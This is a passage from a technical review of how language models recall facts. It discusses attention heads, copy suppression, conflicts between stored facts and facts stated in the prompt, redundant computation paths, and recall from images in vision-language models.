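- Other attributes of the right type: $1 - 1 = 0$
- Other attributes of the same subject: $0 + 0 = 0$
- All other attributes: $0 - 1 = -1$

In this version, the subject head never raises the correct answer's logit. A method based mainly on that logit could miss such a head in a large model, even though the model couldn't answer without it.

Different random starting values could lead to a different mechanism, in which the subject head raises the subject's own attributes, as in the construction of Nichani and colleagues. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads no longer closely matched the idealised version, although the model still recalled every fact. Training can therefore find solutions other than addition, even in a model this small.

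The strongest recent evidence for selection comes from Niwa, Kaneko and Inui's *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026). They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They changed either the relation or the year and measured how the final token's attention to the subject was distributed over the heads in each layer. Changing the relation shifted this distribution much more than changing the year did, in every layer of all four models. This comparison alone isn't very informative, because changing the relation also changes the words at and just before the final token, which changing the year does not.

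Their second experiment is more convincing. They used part of the data to find the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, compared with the year. On the remaining data, they removed only what these heads read from the last subject token. This changed the model's first choice on 63% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, 52% in Ministral-8B and 67% in a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Removing random heads from the same layers with contributions of similar size changed the first choice on only 8% to 12% of prompts.

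In these models, heads whose attention depends on the relation account for much of the recall, whereas Chughtai and colleagues found only a few clear examples of such heads in Pythia 2.8B. The difference could come from the models, the facts, or the five completed examples that Niwa and colleagues put before each question. But Niwa and colleagues didn't check whether heads for other attributes stopped contributing. A head whose attention to Ronaldo fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when the question changed would count as sensitive to the relation but could still add an irrelevant attribute to the sum.

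The same study also found an additive pattern, but for the year rather than the relation. Information about the year can reach the answer through the subject's position or directly through the final token. When the researchers opened one route at a time, the sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open in three models, and 7% below it in the fourth. On the direct route, nearly all the effect depended on MLP layers at the final token, which turned the year into a preference for the right team or office. MLP layers can therefore do more than raise the scores of a whole category of answers, at least when the answer depends on a date.

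To measure how much of recall is selection, researchers could ask a model many questions about the same subjects and record the attention and output of every subject head. They could then recalculate the logits with each head's attention to the subject fixed at its average over the questions. If most answers stayed correct, addition would be enough to explain them. Questions with answers of the same kind, such as a person's birthplace and place of death, would be the most informative, because a fixed set of subject attributes can't distinguish between them.

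## Capital cities: stored facts against facts stated in the prompt

If recall is a sum of contributions, an answer stated in the prompt also adds to that sum. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that contradict what a model has learned, in the form "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland ...". Recalling the stored fact favours "Warsaw", while copying from the prompt favours "London". Because the two mechanisms favour different words, researchers can look for the heads responsible for each.

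Yu and colleagues made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They let the model write a whole sentence and checked which city it contained. Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, gave the capital it had stored 43% of the time and the one stated in the prompt 26% of the time. Most of its other replies repeated the country's name. Stored answers were more common in larger models and for countries that appear often in the Pile, Pythia's training text.

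### Scaling a single head

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to calculate how much more each head adds to the stored city's logit than to the stated city's. They did this on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the stored city and half with the stated one, and looked for heads that consistently added more to the stored city's logit or consistently added more to the stated city's.

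They then multiplied the candidate heads' value vectors, which are computed partway through applying the OV matrix, by a constant $s$. A head's output is linear in these vectors, so it doubles when $s = 2$, becomes zero when $s = 0$, and reverses direction when $s$ is negative. The researchers kept the head and factor that changed the most answers. The selected head was L15H7 for the stored answer and L19H14 for the stated answer.

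Across the full set of prompts, multiplying L15H7's output by a negative number raised stated answers from 26% to 86.2% and reduced stored answers from 43% to 4%. The main text gives the factor as −0.7, but an appendix gives it as −1.5. Either factor does more than remove the head. If L15H7 normally adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London, a factor of −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4, a total change of 3.4, whereas removing the head would change the lead by only 2. The experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the model normally depends on that head.

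Changing answers in the other direction was harder. Strengthening L15H7 raised stored answers only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found a similar asymmetry using a different steering method. A small intervention was enough to make a model copy, but making it recall took a large one and sharply raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also matter for stored facts.

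Yu and colleagues also examined which kinds of words L15H7 affects. They used singular value decomposition to split its OV matrix into output directions and projected each onto the vocabulary. Many of the directions corresponded to places, such as one with "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples" among its top words. They conclude that the head promotes geographical information, not truth in general. However, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the lists show which words the head can affect but not whether it raises or lowers their logits. Scaling another head, L11H11, had a similar effect on the answers, but its directions were harder to interpret.

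Changing L15H7 also affected more than the choice of city. The number of replies that began like the prompt, with "The capital of [country] is", rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the stated city. Stated answers rose by 60 percentage points while stored answers fell by only 39, so many of the gains came from replies that had named neither city. Losing access to "Warsaw" wouldn't explain this. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change makes the model copy more from the prompt, but say this needs further testing.

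### Heads that lower the stated answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It used 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for each of two models, and compared only the probabilities of the stored answer (here "Apple") and the answer stated in the prompt ("Google"). The stored answer was more probable in 4% of cases in GPT-2 small and 30% in Pythia 6.9B.

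In GPT-2 small, the stated answer pulled ahead of the stored answer at the final token after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLP layers. L7H2 and L7H10 accounted for 75% of layer 7's contribution to that lead, and L9H6 and L9H9 for 65% of layer 9's. L10H0 and L10H10 also strongly favoured the stated answer. Only two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favoured the stored answer, and together they made up about 70% of all the contributions towards it.

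L10H7 and L11H10 attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head did. They added less than the average for their layers to the logit of the stored answer, "Apple", so they favored "Apple" mostly by lowering "Google". An extraction head should instead attend to "iPhone" and raise the logit of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these heads' attention from the final token to the stated answer by five, after the softmax, which left their attention to other positions unchanged. The stored answer then scored higher than the stated one about half the time. If the two heads' entire effect on "Google" came from that position and no other component's output changed, the intervention would lower the logit of "Google" by a further 8.7. Multiplying the same attention weight in three heads of Pythia 6.9B (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) also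 raised the stored answer's success rate to about 50%. This intervention doesn't make the heads read more from the subject, so it is poor evidence that they retrieve facts from it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a different function for L10H7. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, which the paper calls *copy suppression*, doesn't require the head to have any information about the right answer.

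Part of the evidence that L10H7 performs copy suppression comes from its weights. When the query to the QK matrix was a token's unembedding vector, the best-matching key in the whole vocabulary was that same token in 95.72% of cases. When the input to the OV matrix was a token, that token was among the ten whose scores fell most in 84.70% of cases. The researchers also removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. The head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions. L11H10 is also a copy suppression head.

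Heads that make a model less likely to predict a repeated name also exist outside GPT-2. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found them in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that suppression developed later in training than copying.

### Do the heads retrieve facts?

The logit difference can't distinguish retrieval from suppression. A head that adds 2 to the logit for "Warsaw" and a head that subtracts 2 from the logit for "London" both score 2, and strengthening either makes "Warsaw" more likely to win. A prompt that states the true capital would distinguish them. Strengthening the first head should still help "Warsaw", but strengthening the second would lower it, because that head suppresses the word the model is about to copy.

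Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, ran this test on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They first reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results, although in GPT-2 strengthening the chosen heads tenfold worked slightly better than fivefold. When they strengthened random heads from the same layers by up to ten times, GPT-2 still mostly gave the answer stated in the prompt, so the effect was specific to the chosen heads.

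With true statements in place of the false ones, strengthening the same heads made the models less accurate. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when the heads were strengthened by a factor of five and below 70% at a factor of ten. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also". Copy suppression predicts this drop. A factor of ten could also disrupt a model in other ways, but accuracy was already falling steadily at smaller factors.

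A second test compared prompts where the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", with the rest. The first kind made up 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the stored answer for 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. About five in six of its right answers therefore came from prompts where it could have copied the answer from the subject. On the other prompts, it gave neither the stored nor the stated answer 45% of the time, so suppressing one word often led to an unrelated one.

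Pythia depended less on hints. Only 28.6% of its prompts had one, and on the rest the change raised the share of stored answers from about 30% to about 40%. Some of these answers probably came from recall. But the strengthened heads didn't necessarily recall them, since lowering the score of "Google" can make "Apple" the top answer if other components have already retrieved it.

A head that produces more right answers when strengthened is therefore not necessarily an extraction head. An extraction head should also raise the attribute's own logit by reading from the subject, and do so when the prompt contains no rival answer. L10H7 and L11H10 don't fit this description. L9H8 in the same model is a better candidate, since Lv and colleagues found that its weights map country names to some of their capitals. The role of L15H7 in Pythia-1.4B is still unclear, because Campregher and colleagues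 didn't test that model. The head's geographical output directions could fit either a head that retrieves capitals or one that suppresses the copying of place names.

### Wording, domains and model size

Whether GPT-2 recalls the stored fact or copies the false one also depends on how closely the question repeats the false statement. When Campregher and colleagues changed only the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", GPT-2 gave the stored answer 22% of the time, up from 4%, without any change to its heads. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, it gave the stored answer less than 1% of the time.

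When Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave the stored answer in just under half of cases. On their selection of prompts, this worked about as well as strengthening the two heads. They also found that, even without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of Ortu and colleagues' 10,000 original prompts. After filtering the prompts again, they still reproduced the main results about attention heads.

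Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models. With the original question, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B never favoured the stored capital over the stated one. When they replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and its equivalents for other countries, the model favoured the stored capital 95% of the time. Results from a single prompt format therefore can't establish how strongly a model relies on its stored facts.

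The effect of a head varies by topic. Scaling L15H7 didn't have the same effect on CounterFact as on capitals; it reduced both stored and stated answers and produced more invalid ones. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made stored answers dominant only for vehicles, computers and electronics, and the internet and telecoms. Product names in the first two categories often begin with the company's name. Such names may explain why Ortu and colleagues found the stored answer at the subject in GPT-2's early layers, which makes that result weaker evidence for subject enrichment than it appears.

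Campregher and colleagues divided the prompts by the kind of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength across these kinds, but none switched between favouring the stored answer and the stated one. In Pythia 6.9B, some heads mattered only for certain kinds of answers, and L24H5 favoured the stated answer for places but the stored answer for languages. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset would miss it. They suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, from different families, and say a proper test would need several sizes from one family.

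A head's role can also change when the facts stay the same. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) replaced the single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same claim. Of the four heads in Gemma-2b that most favoured the stated capital after a single sentence, two favoured the stored capital after a paragraph. This is a problem for methods that remove "memory heads" or "context heads" to control which source a model uses, such as the one in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024).

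Intervening on more components can also work less well. When the prompt included the paragraph, Li and colleagues raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.24 by intervening on three components, but only to 0.14 by intervening on ten. Copy suppression is one possible reason, because a suppression head has less to suppress once other interventions have stopped the copying.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the stated answer, and no comparable heads for the stored one. Switching that head off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between answers depends on more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution misses the ones that matter.

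## Qwen, Llama and redundant paths: does the account hold in other models?

The weak results for Llama 3.1 8B raise the question of whether newer model families recall facts differently, since much of the evidence for the three-stage account comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) compares 17 models from four families. Its main results cover four small ones: GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The last is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it isn't an independent check on the Qwen results.

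For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and intervened at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLP layers mattered most at this position, as in Geva and colleagues' experiments. In the two Qwen-based models, early attention seemed to matter more, but only on some measures.

### Restoration, severing and knockout

*Restoration* follows the same procedure as Wang, Whyte and Xu's test with noise on the subject. The researchers put back one component's original output at the last subject token and measured how far the probability of the answer $o$ recovered:

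$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one output restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

If the noise lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring one attention output raises it to 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.20. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, restoring early attention outputs had a notably large effect.

*Severing* tests whether a restored signal has to pass through a particular component. The researchers restored the subject's vector but forced attention or the MLP layer to keep its noisy output. If the recovery then falls from 0.20 to 0.05, for example, severing has removed 75% of the effect. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

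| Model | Attention severed | MLP layer severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Early attention in the Qwen-based models therefore has a large effect in one test and almost none in the other. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a severed attention layer through other routes, but not a severed MLP layer, because an MLP processes each position separately. Severing attention may also remove little because the restored vector already contains what attention contributed in earlier layers.

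To settle the matter, the researchers used a *knockout* without noise, setting the output of attention or of the MLP layers at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. As in Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, they then compared the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. A token counted as a match if a separate language model gave it a similarity of at least 0.7 to one of those words, so "laptop" would match "computer" (0.71) but "cinema" would not match "movie" (0.68). Blocking early attention substantially reduced enrichment by this measure in the Qwen-based models, while blocking early MLP layers did so in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

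Choe and colleagues consider the knockout the more reliable test of attention. But the knockout covers five layers where severing covers one, inserts zeros instead of a noisy output, and counts words related to the subject instead of measuring the probability of the answer. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The severing results also show that Qwen-2.5-1.5B still depends heavily on an MLP layer, so the experiments better support the claim that early attention plays an additional role than the claim that attention replaces the MLP layers.

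The pattern doesn't follow model families neatly either. In the knockout, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early MLP layers. Early attention clearly contributed in GPT-2 Large in the restoration test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none explained which models relied on attention.

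### Building the subject and reading from it

All three interventions act at the last subject token. In "Beats Music is owned by", they would show how the model builds the vector at "Music", but not how attention at "by" later reads from it. A model could rely more on attention for subject enrichment and still use late extraction heads as GPT-2 does.

Early attention at the subject combines the parts of a name. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, removing attention from the first two layers severely damaged recall of athletes' sports. To check whether this could explain the Qwen results, Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention in the Qwen-based models still had a strong effect, even though there were no parts of a name to combine. It must therefore also do something else, such as reading words before the subject or transforming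 the subject's own token.

In every model, the single-token prompts also increased the effect at the token just after the subject. The researchers suggest that a one-token name gives the model too little room to accumulate facts, so it continues accumulating them at the next position. If so, heads at the final token may read part of a fact from that position instead of from the last subject token.

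Niwa and colleagues provide evidence about both steps in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, using dated prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Blocking attention from the name to the year in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right team. Blocking attention from the final token to the year had little effect until the middle layers. They then copied the vector at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This raised the logit of the team for the first year and lowered that of the team for the second, but hardly changed the logits of the player's other teams.

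The subject's vector therefore depends on the year, and the change is mostly specific to the player. A general "year" component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Here attention helps build the subject in Llama as well as Qwen, probably because the prompt puts useful information before the name.

The final token also reads from the subject in both models, since removing what the relation-sensitive heads read from the subject often changed the model's first choice. This is direct evidence of late reading from the subject in a Qwen model, whatever the balance between attention and MLP layers earlier on.

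### Minimal computation paths

Hochman and colleagues examined more closely how much processing the subject needs before the model can answer. They define a *minimal computation path* as a set of layers, applied in order to the subject's vectors, that is enough to produce the right answer but no longer enough if any layer is removed. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths, so a minimal path isn't necessarily the shortest one.

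Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The search works as follows:

1. Find out when the subject is ready. If the vectors at "Angela Merkel" stay frozen from a very early layer, the model continues with a word such as "The". If they stay frozen from layer 9, it answers "German", so the path can end at layer 9.
2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English", and save the vectors at his name. These will replace Merkel's vectors in every skipped layer, so that a skipped layer can't secretly pass on information about her.
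3. Skip as many layers as possible. When the researchers feed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 5, the model answers "English", so this jump is too long. When they feed them into layer 4, it answers "German".
4. Repeat the search from the output of layer 4. The longest jump that works now leads to layer 8. The search ends when the subject's vectors need no further processing.

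To look for an alternative path, the researchers reran the search without the limit from step 1. They found another working path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. The table compares the averages. Path length counts the embedding as a step.

| | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
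| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The primary paths in Llama are less scattered than the paper's title suggests, since only 33.1% of them skip any layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, at least one hybrid path that joined the early part of a primary path to the later part of the alternative one also worked.

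These results make it unlikely that a fact depends on one particular layer, but they don't show that models normally use the alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues say that the deeper paths may be remnants of training that play no part in an ordinary run. The depth of an alternative path also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Bill Gates's, the average alternative path in Llama ended at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93. The share of facts with alternative paths could also be higher than reported, because a search that always takes the longest jump will miss other combinations of layers.

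In a test that bears on extraction, the researchers replaced the subject's vectors with the other person's after the primary path had finished. Llama then failed on 99.5% of prompts and Qwen on 99.4%. Other positions therefore still need to read the subject after the attribute is available there, as the three-stage account predicts. The test doesn't show whether the final token reads the subject directly, and the replacement also supplies a rival answer, which makes failure more likely.

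Some reading happens earlier than the account suggests. In about half of the primary paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer along the path also had to pass information from the subject to later positions. Around 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to process the name. The information could be part of the name rather than the attribute. Most of the prompts also state the relation before the subject, so the vectors at the name can depend on the question. They can't in "Beats Music is owned by", where the relation comes after the name.

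### What an ablation can miss

Redundancy makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose an extraction head adds 3 logits to "German". After researchers remove it, a later head that normally adds 0.5 logits adds 2. The logit falls by only 1.5, half of what the removed head contributed. More generally,

$$\text{measured drop} = d - r$$

where $d$ is the head's direct contribution and $r$ is the extra amount that later components add in response. If $r$ is as large as $d$, the ablation shows no effect, even though the head was doing the work before.

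This is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023 as the "hydra effect". Other researchers have found *backup heads*, which take over a function only when something disrupts the heads that normally perform it. Hochman and colleagues note that work on the hydra effect has mainly concerned information reaching the final token, where extraction heads write. Their own percentages instead concern alternative layers for processing the subject.

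A component can also look unimportant without any self-repair. If the right answer leads by 6 logits and a head contributes 3 of them, removing the head leaves the answer in first place, so accuracy doesn't change. This may partly explain why removing dozens of heads linked to products and their makers hardly affected accuracy in the Llama models that Elhelo and Geva tested.

Results from the dated prompts of Niwa and colleagues show how common this kind of redundancy is. The year can affect the answer through the subject or directly through the final token, and each route can increase the right answer's lead over the answer for another year. Among prompts where at least one route increased that lead on its own, each route did so on its own in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Blocking one route would therefore often leave useful information in the other.

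However, both routes seem to contribute all the time, rather than acting as backups for each other. The gains from opening each route alone roughly add up to the gain from opening both. If the routes were backups, each would supply almost the full gain alone, and the separate gains would add up to more than the combined one. Blocking one route should therefore reveal its share of the answer's lead, even if the answer itself stays the same.

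Each route's contribution depends on the relation. For political and other positions, the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain in all four models, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams. Facts that relied more on the subject in one model tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.82. At least for these prompts, part of the variation comes from the facts rather than from differences between model families.

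Researchers can prevent self-repair by holding later components fixed, as Chughtai and colleagues did when they removed only direct effects. But this can miss what attention contributes through those later components. Niwa and colleagues copied the information that the final token reads from the year into a prompt with a different year, which restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers' leads. With the MLP layers at the final token held fixed, the same change restored at most 1%, so a test of direct effects alone would have missed nearly all of this attention's contribution. To estimate self-repair in factual recall, researchers would need to measure an extraction head's direct contribution and the total drop after its removal, and track how each later component responds.

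### Recall inside longer answers

Most of these experiments end with a single token, but people usually ask questions that need longer answers. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to find separate components for recalling facts and for reasoning. Removing the components linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Removing those linked to reasoning lowered recall accuracy by 3% and reasoning accuracy by 14%. They used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points in recall would be four or five answers.

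The study's abstract reports the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but the experimental setup describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The claim that early layers recall and late layers reason also conflicts with the study's cross-validated results, in which layers 17, 19 and 25 favour recall and layers 1 and 2 favour reasoning. Some of the reasoning prompts state every necessary fact. One says that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The heads that favour these prompts may simply read from the context. The study doesn't test whether the relation reaches the final token before the subject.

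Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that transplanted relation vectors, give a more detailed account in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*. They studied questions such as "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?" in Gemma2-9B and Llama2-7B. The model first writes that Harry Potter is a fictional character, then that he therefore can't book a flight, and finally answers no. The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They used activation patching to find the most important heads for each key word, then checked where those heads attended.

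Just before the model writes "fictional", the attention heads raise the scores of both "fictional" and other words that fit Harry Potter, such as "wizard". Neither scores clearly higher in the combined attention output. The MLP layers favour "fictional", most strongly in layer 37 of 42. Wang and colleagues conclude that heads retrieve several candidate facts and MLP layers then reorder them.

To test this, they removed the ten most important heads, which lowered the probabilities of the chosen fact and the final answer by 30% to 60%. Removing ten random heads lowered them by at most 2%. Some drop was expected because the researchers had selected the ten heads for their effects, but the contrast is large. Removing the MLP layer that seemed to do the reordering lowered the chosen fact's probability by 42% in Gemma2-9B and by 52% in Llama2-7B. These drops show that the layer matters, but they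 don't establish that it works by comparing candidates.

Heads that read from the subject therefore have a role here too, but they do less of the selecting than in the original account. They also read from the end of the question, where the model has already stored some facts about the subject. "Wizard" ends up stronger than "fictional" at the subject, but weaker at the end of the question. One explanation is that the model starts selecting the relevant fact before it begins to answer.

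*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* describes similar roles for attention and MLP layers when a model lists several answers, such as the cities of a country. Attention carries information about the subject, and MLP layers promote all the possible answers. Attention then reads the answers the model has already given and suppresses them, and MLP layers strengthen this suppression.

Many errors in the longer answers also occur during selection. Wang and colleagues examined 167 questions that Gemma2-9B got wrong and attributed 74% of the errors to an irrelevant or incorrect fact. The fact the model needed was usually among its five most likely next tokens. For example, when asked whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect, the model correctly described her as the Greek goddess of the underworld, but the relevant fact was her connection with spring and vegetation.

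## When the subject is a picture: recall in vision-language models

Someone might upload a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and ask which country it is in, without naming the glacier. The model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall that it is in Argentina. Many vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, contain a language model first trained on text alone, so researchers can test whether a picture triggers the same recall process as a name.

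Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe how a picture enters LLaVA, an openly released family of these models. A separate network called a vision encoder, $g$, turns the image $X_v$ into a list of vectors. A projection $W$ then maps these into the space of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model receives them in front of the question's own embeddings $H_t$:

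$$\text{input} = [\,W g(X_v),\; H_t\,]$$

From then on, every layer processes the image vectors as if they were words. One picture takes up about 575 positions in LLaVA, and the evidence for what it shows may be spread over hundreds of them. No position marks the end of a name, so there is no last subject token where facts can accumulate. The image also comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents the image positions from attending to the question.

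Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared LLaVA's image vectors with the language model's word embeddings. The average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.06 to 0.08, which they take as evidence that the early layers can't use image vectors the way they use words. This is weak evidence by itself, because a word's embedding can also be nearly perpendicular to most others.

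### Two steps in one pass

Venhoff and colleagues argue that when the subject is a picture, the model has to form a representation of the entity before it can look up facts about it, but each layer runs only once per token. Suppose MLP layers 2 to 10 hold the link between the glacier and Argentina. If the prompt names the glacier, the model may have identified it by layer 2, and all nine layers can contribute. If the model recognises the glacier in a photograph only at layer 18, those layers have already run.

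Researchers had earlier proposed the same explanation for errors on text questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?". The model has to identify the inventor first, and by then it may have passed the layers that hold facts about his mother. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses vocabulary projection and finds this kind of order, with the transition from the first step to the second at layer 5 in the model it examines.

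The order isn't always strict. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the entity from a later step is often easier to read at the last token than the entity from an earlier step, even in shallow layers. A model may have some information about the answer before it clearly identifies the intermediate entity, and this could happen with pictures too.

### Fourteen models with and without the name

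To measure the loss, Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help write 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They asked each vision-language model to name what the picture showed and discarded the question if the model named it incorrectly. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions, then gave the same questions to its text backbone, the original language model, with the subject's name in place of the picture.

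Eleven of the 14 models were less accurate with the picture. The table shows nine of the 14. Its last two columns come from a second run in which the models had to reason in a few sentences before answering.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
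| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more than a third of its accuracy, while Gemma-3-12B lost nothing. Gemma 3 has no separate backbone because Google trained it on pictures and text together, so both of its accuracy figures come from the same model. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still lost 12 points. The smallest gaps, such as two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be due to chance.

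Discarding pictures could have biased the comparison if the models failed on particular kinds of subjects. Venhoff and colleagues checked 100 of the pictures that Pixtral-12B had misidentified and found no such pattern, but they didn't repeat the check for the LLaVA models.

The LLaVA comparison also mixes two changes, because LLaVA's developers adjusted the language model's weights when they trained it on pictures. That could have made some facts harder to recall in any form. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same model each question with the subject's name and with its picture. On 925 well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos that LLaVA-1.5-7B could identify, its accuracy was 45.3% with the name and 27.6% with the picture, so the picture itself causes a large loss. One common mistake was to name the person in the picture when asked for that person's spouse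 or parent.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap in seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. The models answered 84.70% of questions correctly when given the subject's name and an uninformative image, such as random pixels, but only 42.05% when they had to rely on the picture. The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They then removed questions the model could guess without either. These filters confirm that the model knows the fact, but they also widen the gap, because the first favours prompts with a name and the second removes questions that the model would probably have got right with the picture.

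Some of the loss may come from a more general difficulty in using what the models recognise, rather than from a problem with recalling stored facts. In one of Ashok and colleagues' tests, the models had to add or multiply a handwritten digit, which doesn't require any facts about an entity. They got 98.66% right when the question stated the digit but 31.28% when they had to take it from the picture.

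### Signs of late recognition

Venhoff and colleagues then compared three LLaVA models with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out which layers they use for recall. Their first method was *attribution patching*, which estimates the result of activation patching from gradients, so the model needn't run again for every component. They added noise to the name's embeddings or to the image vectors and gave each attention or MLP output a score:

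$$\text{score} = \left|\, G \cdot (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{noisy}}) \,\right|$$

Here $h$ is the component's output, taken without and with noise, and $G$ is the gradient of the resulting change in the prediction. A high score means that restoring the output would noticeably affect the prediction, but the absolute value removes the sign, so the effect could be helpful or harmful.

When the prompt contained the name, all the language models relied on early attention and MLP layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the final token. When given a picture instead, Gemma and Qwen relied on the same two groups of layers, while the LLaVA models relied only on the later group.

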